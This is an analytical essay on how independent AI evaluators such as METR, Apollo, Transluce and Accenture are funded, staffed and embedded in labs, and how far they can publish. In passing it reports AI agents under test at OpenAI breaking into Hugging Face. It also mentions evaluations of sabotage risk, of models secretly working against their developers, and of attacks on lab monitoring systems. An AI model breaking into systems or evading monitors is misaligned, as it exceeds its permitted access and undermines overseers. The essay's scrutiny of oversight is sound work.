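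A second problem is that reviewing a lab's procedures may not be routine work. METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey needed people who understood AI research well enough to see why the questions were misleading. An ordinary auditor might have confirmed only that Anthropic had carried out a survey.

### How many evaluators a government would need

Stein and colleagues estimate that a country the size of the United States would need hundreds of government staff to evaluate advanced AI. They based this partly on staffing for comparable work in other fields, adjusted for the size of each industry. In aviation, for instance, they counted 1,822 people overseeing an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 for every $1 billion. The American generative AI industry then had revenue of about $25 billion, so it would need around 720 people at the same ratio.

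| What the government checks | Staff | Staff if AI had the same ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings | 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

Some of these numbers are fragile. The nuclear estimate is high because the researchers divided about 36 staff by a market worth only around half a billion dollars. The figure for company accounts includes two officials who deal with the audit regulator but leaves out the regulator's own hundreds of employees. Revenue is also a poor guide to how much testing is needed, as the researchers acknowledge. If a lab doubles its sales of the same model, evaluators don't have twice as much to test.

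Their other method is more persuasive because it starts from the work required. They estimated how many people each kind of test would need if the risks proved serious. A standard benchmark might take one to three people for a week. Four harder kinds of test would each take 10 to 100 people for a month for every major model. These include attempts by weapons experts to get dangerous help from a model, and studies of how a model affects its users.

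Together, the four tests would take 40 to 400 months of work per model. If labs released one major model a month, a government would need 40 to 400 full-time staff for these tests alone. AI agents can now do some of the routine work, which should reduce the number of staff needed.

CAISI would be at the bottom of that range. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, including overheads, its $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The House bill's $20 million would pay for 80, and Obernolte's $100 million for 400. Britain's institute was already within the range in 2025, with more than 100 technical staff, although many of them do research instead of testing new models.

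### The case for state evaluators

Government evaluators can use classified information that private evaluators usually can't see, such as what intelligence agencies know about biological weapons, which helps in testing whether a model could help someone build one. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list this access among the main advantages of having government institutes design tests, but they warn against exaggerating its importance. Much of the testing for biological risk needs no clearance, since evaluators can test how well a model solves ordinary laboratory problems. Governments can also give selected outsiders clearance or hire them to work alongside officials, though this takes money and coordination.

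A legislature could also give a state institute the power to demand a model, inspect a lab's offices and question its staff. It might give a private evaluator some of these powers, but more reluctantly, because a private body could then demand a company's trade secrets. This advantage is mostly theoretical for now, because the British institute has depended on goodwill and the labs' 2024 agreements with its American counterpart were voluntary. Both have had much the same problem with access as METR.

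The strongest argument for government-funded evaluation is that a government institute can publish an unwelcome result without losing a customer or a grant. A private evaluator that needs a lab's fees has a reason to produce results the lab will like, which Thurnherr and colleagues see as a threat to its impartiality. An evaluator that relies on donors may have to prove that its donors' beliefs about AI haven't influenced its work.

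The government that oversees the institute may still want to please the labs. On the day it renamed the institute in February 2025, the British government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's AI in public services. The package that gave the institute another £120 million in October 2026 included a separate laboratory to detect biological threats. That laboratory will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. It won't test those companies, so the credits don't compromise its work. But if the institute found a serious fault in one of the companies' models, it would have to report it to a government that was relying on their help.

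## METR, an evaluator funded by donations

METR relies mainly on donations, as the first public interest law firms did, and takes no fees from the labs. Ministers can't redirect it, and no lab can end its work by cancelling a contract. But METR needs the labs' permission to test their internal models, and some wealthy funders of AI safety work have also invested in those labs.

### From the Alignment Research Center to METR

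Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in 2022 and began testing whether AI models could carry out dangerous tasks on their own. Her team, first called ARC Evals, started inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that worked on making AI systems do what people intend. In late 2023 the team became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. An old METR job advert, *Engineering Lead*, still contains the earlier name.

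ARC had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 before the model's release in March 2023. OpenAI didn't let the team fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). It also never gave the team the final version, which was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that judging the model's dangers reliably would require both. The team ran a similar pilot on Anthropic's Claude.

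In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), METR corrected people who had mistaken these pilots for audits, describing the work as informal and "not providing meaningful oversight". Its confidentiality agreements gave it no right to share its findings outside the labs, and there was no formal expectation that the results would affect a release. METR said its main aim was to develop tests that governments, labs or other evaluators could use, and that it didn't need to become an auditor to succeed.

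This correction was unlikely to bring METR money or influence, which is a reason to take its later admissions about its own limits seriously. But the episode also shows how easily a lab can get credit for outside testing without accepting any obligation.

The labs gave METR more access over the next two years. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release and was persuaded by the experience to attempt something similar for the whole industry. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its models carried a very low risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic supplied drafts both with and without its redactions, so the reviewers could see what the public would not.

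Even with better access, it may be too early to call this work auditing, because an auditor normally checks a company against an accepted standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view.

### Where the money comes from

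METR's first large grant came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the nonprofit TED. The group's members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott. The group raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*.

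A year later, METR was seeking much more. It told donors that each of its three main research areas could use about $5 million in 2026, for a total of $15 million, nearly as much as its whole share of the Audacious money.

METR now thanks many donors on its website, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Some of its money comes from pooled funds, which combine gifts from many people, and some comes on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Security Institute is also a donor. The European Union's AI Office pays METR for technical advice under a contract that METR calls a small part of its income.

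METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It now also refuses gifts that employees of frontier labs make or direct. In 2025 it was still open to donations from lab employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as lab employees supplied less than half of its funding. The newer rule is a sacrifice, because people at the labs are unusually interested in this work and unusually able to fund it.

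The rule doesn't cover free use of the labs' models, which METR calls "significant". Gyges argues that METR can't be financially independent of Anthropic while it accepts tokens worth millions of dollars, since tokens are what the labs sell. METR uses them for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a lab withdrew them, METR could use donors' money to pay for the lab's public models and do less work. It would be safer for METR to ask donors to pay for public models from the start, though donations can't buy access to models that a lab hasn't released.

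METR's list of donors doesn't give amounts, and its confidentiality policy covers funding as well as relationships with labs. Some donors may have good reasons to stay private, but readers can't tell whether METR depends on its largest donor for a tenth of its budget or half of it.

### Staff and salaries

In August 2026, Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised the money it needed and that a shortage of people was now the main limit on its growth. She wanted a team many times larger. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, puts METR's staff at 35 and its highest advertised salary at $503,000. METR offers between $209,000 and $555,000 in an advert for a technical post in Berkeley, California.

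A year earlier, METR had told donors that fundraising was somewhat limiting its hiring because it competed with labs whose pay was rising very fast. Money still affects how many people it can employ. At $500,000 each, the $17 million from the Audacious Project would pay 34 people for one year. Most of METR's staff probably earn less than that, but an evaluator that recruits from the same small group as the labs do has to pay close to what the labs pay. The lawyers who founded the early public interest firms accepted much less than they could have earned elsewhere, which helped those firms survive on small grants.

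METR has still managed to hire. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions recruits from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and several contractors who became permanent staff.

Gyges thinks METR is far too small to check Anthropic, which employs thousands, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations. That fraction may be larger than Gyges supposes, since METR's website lists 25 people as technical staff, although some of them do general research or maintain software. But the criticism about size is fair. METR also works with several other labs and has already assigned six people to work inside Anthropic.

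### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR's most ambitious project so far is the *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, for which it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed each company as a whole, including its internal use of AI, so that it could repeat the assessment at regular intervals. Most earlier evaluations had covered one model around the time of its release.

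METR tested the companies' internal models, studied the information the companies supplied, and then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could publish, and could ask METR to omit or anonymize them. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made small corrections and added some information in response, but the companies had no right to approve or block the report.

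This was better than METR's earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit some evaluations to the lab for approval. But companies could withdraw silently, so a fifth company could have taken part and dropped out, and readers would have seen the same report about four.

METR is open about how its need for good relations with the labs affected its work. It had "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions, and it disclosed a redaction only if it judged the missing facts highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

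Avoiding comparisons between labs is a more serious concession than leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim, which is just good editing. A legislator or customer would want to know which lab was the least careful, and the labs would have more reason to improve if the report ranked them.

An adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, makes a stronger accusation in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*. According to the adviser, unnamed insiders said they couldn't criticise labs publicly without losing access to the labs' models. Anonymous reports are weak evidence, but METR's own account describes the same pressure in milder terms. It is more convincing because METR had good reason to leave it out.

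METR planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's deeper study that autumn, which suggests that labs may ask for more secrecy when they let evaluators see more.

### Conflicts of interest

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a useful test from METR's policy. METR first lists any potential conflicts of the staff working on an assessment and what those people contributed. It then asks whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading the list.

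The test's weakness is that METR applies it to itself. Its staff know and like one another, so they would have trouble guessing how their friendships would look to a stranger.

A 2026 case showed how hard these judgments can be. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation that September. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation finished.

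That answers the most obvious objection, because the investigator's spouse was not yet helping to run the company's foundation during the investigation. A strict policy would also cover any period when such an appointment was under discussion, since the prospect of a job can influence people too.

Barnes worked at Google DeepMind as well as OpenAI, and Curi notes that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Curi's sources at AI companies and in the safety field reply that AI research has always been a small world and that people from the labs are well suited to testing models. The point about skill is fair, but METR could hire people from the labs without sharing a research centre with lab staff, and moving offices would be one of the easier ways for it to look more independent.

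Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. The firm would only need to ask who had lived with, worked with or received money from whom, which doesn't require understanding AI. This would be a better check than METR's own judgment if the firm could publish the answers.

Bak-Coleman also criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that wants labs to accept independent evaluators. People move between these organisations, the labs and the charities that fund AI safety. Rajiv Dattani, for instance, sits on METR's board, used to be its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. An evaluator's mistakes are less likely to come to light if the people best able to find them have the same friends and donors.

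### Whether Anthropic's investors pay for METR

Gyges also argues that the donations METR receives are linked to Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large donor to AI safety that was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Gyges says its main funders have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded ARC while METR was still part of ARC, and several prominent METR employees used to work for the foundation.

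Gyges then claims that METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone involved understood the money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. METR's list of donors doesn't include RAND, Coefficient Giving, or Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money. The list ends with thanks to "many others", so an omission doesn't rule out a grant. But in its announcement of the Audacious grant, METR describes RAND only as its partner in Canary, and no public grant record supports the $10 million claim, so it should count as an allegation.

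METR's published list contains a better-documented link, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Most of the money the fund distributes comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, invested in the same round. As worded on its website, METR's rule against gifts from lab employees doesn't mention a lab's investors or former staff.

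Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity, the charity set up pollution inspectors, and staff moved freely between all of them. Most people would probably distrust those inspectors, which shows why passing money through a nonprofit doesn't guarantee an evaluator's independence. But oil investors would normally want the inspectors to find little pollution, whereas many investors who give to AI safety groups fear the technology and want more people to know about its dangers. Their shares also give them a reason to prefer good news about Anthropic. An evaluator trying to please them might exaggerate the danger of AI while going easy on one company.

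Nothing in METR's published work proves that it has done this, and its review of Anthropic's staff survey was quite harsh. Still, METR could reassure readers by publishing how much each large donor gave and which of them hold shares in a frontier lab. Refusing money from donors who hold such shares would remove more doubt, but it would exclude several of the people who have supported this work the longest.

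### Epoch AI's list of donors

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and runs its own model tests, already publishes most of this information. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, nearly always with the amount.

| Donor | Listed gifts, June 2022 to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47.8 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 |
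| Five other donors together | $965,000 |

Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the listed money. Before its most recent grant, an unusually large $22.7 million in October 2026, its share was about 93%. The figures leave out smaller gifts, a grant from Schmidt Sciences for which Epoch gives no amount, and Epoch's income from paid work.

Coefficient Giving could therefore end most of Epoch's public research by funding something else. Epoch's other donors have given about $2.2 million since early 2023, or roughly $600,000 a year, which might pay for one senior researcher at METR's top salary. Epoch is at least as exposed to Coefficient Giving's decisions as MALDEF was to the Ford Foundation's.

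Some of Epoch's other income comes from the companies whose models it tests. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have been clients, and OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch says it seeks full control over what it publishes and charges at least as much as commercial consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients. It also invests part of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares. This might help it financially if AI grows quickly, but if Epoch held shares in a company it assessed, it would breach Anthropic's condition that evaluators own no such shares.

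Judging by these lists, METR has a wider range of donors and stricter rules about lab money, while Epoch is far more open about the amounts it receives. An evaluator could easily combine METR's rules with Epoch's openness. They also share some donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so both could be hurt at once if a few donors changed their minds.

### Whether evaluators delay regulation

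Some of METR's harshest critics share its fear that people could lose control of AI. The ControlAI adviser thinks evaluators have made this more likely by taking money and talent away from the campaign for strict laws.

In explaining how evaluations would reduce the danger, Apollo Research assumed that regulations would require outside audits and require action if the results were worrying. The adviser objects that no such regulations existed, so a lab could release a model whatever an evaluator found. As far as the adviser knew, no outside evaluation had ever blocked or delayed a release.

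The adviser also accuses evaluators of reversing the burden of proof. When leading experts warn that a technology could cause human extinction, the company building it should have to prove that its work is safe before continuing. Evaluators instead search for evidence that a particular model is dangerous, and the company continues unless they find it. Yet evaluators cannot prove a model safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that its tests are not comprehensive and that it doesn't aim to call any system "safe". A politician who hears that evaluators found no serious danger may still be reassured.

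Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, is friendlier to evaluators but worries that people will learn to ignore them. If a lab releases a model despite alarming test results and nothing terrible happens, opponents of regulation can use that release to dismiss the next warning. Leicht wants someone, though not necessarily the evaluator, to say clearly after each test whether the lab should release the model. He also expects opponents to point out that the same donors fund evaluators and the groups that campaign for compulsory evaluations, which can look like an attempt to create demand for the evaluators' work.

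One reader replied to the ControlAI adviser that lawmakers find it much easier to require outside checks when organisations able to carry them out already exist, because the law then only has to make the labs cooperate. Another said that the public has to persuade legislators to regulate either way. This reader noted that American drug companies did not have to prove that their products worked until 1962, after a public disaster and decades of weaker laws.

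Events have since given both sides some support. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of AI companies, though the audits check only whether companies keep their own promises. Massachusetts is considering a stricter bill that would require an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that there aren't enough qualified people to do what the Massachusetts bill would require. There would be even fewer without METR and similar groups.

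Legislators don't have to wait for a complete profession of evaluators before passing a law. Sara Jacobs, a member of Congress who is preparing a federal bill, told Irwin that the government would do some of the work while independent organisations grew. Law school clinics and the court rules that let their students practise also developed at the same time.

The claim that evaluators have crowded out campaigns for regulation is much harder to prove, because the adviser would need to know what METR's donors and staff would otherwise have done. Foundations such as Pew and Packard might never have paid for a campaign to ban superintelligence. The claim is more plausible for staff, since a gifted researcher at METR could have advised legislators instead. The adviser also recommends that donors support ControlAI, which competes with evaluators for the same money.

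METR's work has helped people who want stronger AI laws. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article in the Secure AI Now newsletter, presents the *Frontier Risk Report* as a model for what Congress should require. In September 2026, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable facts about what AI systems had actually done (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

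The complaint about the burden of proof is more persuasive. METR found Anthropic's staff survey inadequate, but used other evidence to reach the same conclusion instead of leaving Anthropic to produce better evidence. Readers learned more about the risk as a result, but Anthropic did not have to repair its argument. METR could publish its own estimate and still ask the lab to redo the work, though for now it has no power to insist.

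## Evaluators paid or hosted by the labs they assess

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting METR and other outside evaluators work inside their offices. These evaluators see far more than a customer can. The labs still choose the evaluators and can remove information from what they publish, and in one case the lab also pays for the work.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside labs

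Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argues that such a test could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

METR reports that evaluators had already found new vulnerabilities during each of two short visits to AI labs. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI.

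Embedded evaluators stay longer and see more. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes people who watch models as they are trained, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to employees. But access doesn't make up for poor methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

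### What the labs promised in September 2026

That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing that every frontier lab give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. In the passage Gyges quotes, the team would verify that the lab was following its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the lab trained its models. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not other labs did.

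Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, reports that Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also endorsed embedding outsiders, and welcomes their statements.

Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this pledge is much weaker than Altman's or Amodei's, because a lab could keep it by asking an outside firm to test a finished model. When OpenAI announced its first agreements in November, it presented them as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) took this as a sign of retreat, although he was glad that OpenAI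 had made the agreements voluntarily.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work alongside the staff of some banks. But those supervisors have legal powers, so a bank can't dismiss them after an unwelcome report. Gyges objects that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has at the company.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On 18 September Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes trying to make models misbehave, assessing whether they do what their developers intend, and testing safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

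Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, which could pay 400 people $500,000 each if it all went to salaries. METR had 35 staff that August, after raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. If Accenture trains even a fraction of that number well, it will ease the shortage of evaluators considerably.

Accenture could also survive losing the contract more easily than a small nonprofit could, since $200 million would be roughly 0.3% of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But it has a lot of other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that Accenture would set up a business group for Anthropic's Claude models and train about 30,000 staff to use them. Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in its largest deployment so far. The two companies also planned joint products for banks, health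 care and government.

A serious fault in Claude would therefore hurt Accenture as well as Anthropic. Accenture could separate its evaluators from its sales staff, and the evaluators may well do honest work. The greater danger, as with the business-funded law firms, is that nobody will propose asking the most awkward question. Accenture is also investing its own money in a service with only a handful of possible customers, so other labs will be watching how it treats Anthropic.

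Anthropic has said openly that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and that money from a pooled fund or from government would be better than paying the evaluator itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company is paying directly because neither alternative exists yet. That is a reasonable excuse for starting this way, but the labs could set up a pooled fund themselves. Even with a pooled fund, Accenture's other business with Anthropic would still create a conflict of interest.

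### METR inside Anthropic

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to its internal tools. METR, a nonprofit, takes no fee. Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, a point Boero (2026) makes in the headline *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators, including a company it pays, have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

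The arrangement soon produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a finding Anthropic probably didn't welcome.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. The public version of the August risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

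METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public wording, "less than two". The public wording wasn't false, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3, and nobody outside the company could have corrected that impression without seeing both versions.

Anthropic heavily redacted METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so the access helped readers less. METR says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. That ambiguity made it more important for readers to see the evidence, because it is harder to take an evaluator's word for a difficult judgement than for a simple fact.

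### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each of the four organizations has its own subject to assess and sees only what OpenAI has agreed to show it.

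| Evaluator | Subject | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a later test of OpenAI's monitoring is planned |
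| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch problems such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment, while OpenAI covers computing power and supplies devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The final report will list what Transluce asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected the conclusions.

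OpenAI also approves the people Transluce sends. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are sensible concerns. But a lab could use the same power to keep out a harsh critic, so evaluators should disclose any rejections as well as any refusals of access.

The most damaging term lets Transluce study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but forbids it from publishing any of the results. Evaluators wanted to work inside labs largely because a model could be dangerous before its release, and the public will learn nothing from Transluce about that danger. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This could lead to action inside OpenAI, but outsiders won't know what the committee read or whether it acted.

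Within weeks, Apollo said OpenAI had limited its access during the pilot. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, as saying OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo thought the restrictions might leave it unable to say whether models could act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI described a broader pilot that included access to models, training records and monitoring information, as well as computing power and help from staff.

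Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, so it knew it was accepting a compromise. It could complain publicly because the agreement let it describe the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential. A lab gives up little by granting them, and in this case they let Apollo tell the public about a weakness months before any report was due.

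### How the terms compare

| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Anthropic pays | No fee | No fee for METR or Transluce |
| Access | Less than METR has | Close to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff |
| Publication | More limited rights than METR has | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Evaluators publish; OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |
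| Duration | Investment planned over five years | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| If the lab ends it | Accenture loses a contract and perhaps other business | METR loses access but no fees | The evaluators lose access and the chance of a further round |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these on money and access. If Anthropic asked METR's staff to leave, METR's donors would still be paying them. But METR would have spent months learning Anthropic's systems, and much of that knowledge would quickly go out of date.

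The short pilots at OpenAI create a different pressure. Transluce and OpenAI intend to agree on a broader assessment for early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report at about the time it is negotiating for better access. It would be safer for a lab to commit to the second round before the evaluator writes anything about the first.

Delays in publishing findings can be justified. An evaluator that finds a way around a lab's security should give the lab time to fix the flaw before publishing, as security researchers normally do. A delay is harder to defend if the finding concerns a model's behaviour and the lab releases the model in the meantime. An agreement could give the lab a fixed number of days for repairs and require the evaluator to publish before the release.

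### Why the labs want to redact

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because malicious people could use it, and some, such as details of its computing power and training methods, because it is commercially sensitive.

Anthropic redacted METR's acceleration study to keep rivals from learning methods that had made its work faster. This concern isn't purely commercial, because if AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing those methods could make the problem worse. Labs also have to consider evaluators' own security. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but the incident helps explain why labs prefer evaluators to use company equipment on company premises.

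A broad right to redact conflicts with much of the purpose of outside evaluation. Cotra argues that evaluators should publish their conclusions and as much of their evidence as they can. Rival labs mostly learn about one another's safety work from public documents, and they need enough detail to copy what works. Scientists outside the industry need the facts to join the argument over safety standards. Publishing evidence also lets others judge the quality of the evaluator's work.

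Cotra's first point is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's position, because a detailed account of how a lab trains and monitors its models might help a rival make its own models both safer and more capable. In a lawsuit, a judge would decide which effect matters more, but at Anthropic the company itself decides, even though it wants the secrecy.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce has a better procedure for disagreements over redactions. Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to the foundation that oversees the company. An outside referee with a security clearance would be more convincing, and could check a disputed paragraph without making it public.

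The agreements also differ in how they limit redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This promise is useful but will be difficult to enforce, because embarrassing information about a lab's internal work is nearly always confidential too. The disclosure rights in all these agreements partly reduce this problem, since a company that removed evidence for weak reasons would have to expect the evaluator to tell readers that something important was missing.

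### What employees can tell evaluators

Talking to staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a lab. An engineer may know things that no document mentions, such as that a team skipped a test or that everyone ignores a certain alarm. Apollo can publish what it learns from these conversations only if it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

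The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and from employees who misunderstand projects they don't work on. It also lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report whenever there is no other evidence for it. Apollo can use the remark as a lead and may find proof if it has access to training records, but that will be much harder if OpenAI keeps the access narrow.

Employees also have to think about their jobs when they talk to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three researchers over allegations that they had shared information with METR. A company has a right to protect its secrets, and an agreement with an evaluator doesn't let employees share whatever they like. But staff who don't know exactly what they may say will probably say less. A lab that wants candid conversations should tell employees in writing which subjects they can discuss with an embedded evaluator, and promise not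 to punish them for it.

### Evaluators with other commercial interests

METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders hoping to sell the organisation to a lab. Goodfire is a company, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be worth more without the deal. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but its investors would still have an interest in a future offer, and a report that angered OpenAI might make one less likely.

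Goodfire's work for OpenAI also differs in purpose from the others, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and welcomes it anyway. It is fine for a lab to get expert help, but the public shouldn't count a consultant as an independent check on it.

Apollo promotes a monitoring product called Watcher alongside its research. If it sold Watcher to a lab, it would have a reason to please that lab. Even without such a sale, Apollo could benefit from persuading people that existing monitoring is poor, and one of the questions in its OpenAI pilot is whether the reasoning behind a model's misbehaviour would be detectable. These incentives could exist whatever Apollo's legal form, because a nonprofit can depend on sales almost as much as a company does. Apollo could reduce the concern by refusing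 to sell Watcher to any lab it assesses and publishing how much of its income comes from the product.

The dispute over FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, arose after its developer, Epoch AI, agreed to keep quiet about OpenAI's funding. Epoch introduced the test in November 2024 without naming OpenAI, and disclosed the funding only on 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. Earlier models had scored below 2%. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems for the test hadn't known who was paying.

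OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check the results itself. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell its contributors. Epoch had accepted a contract that barred this until around the time of the o3 announcement.

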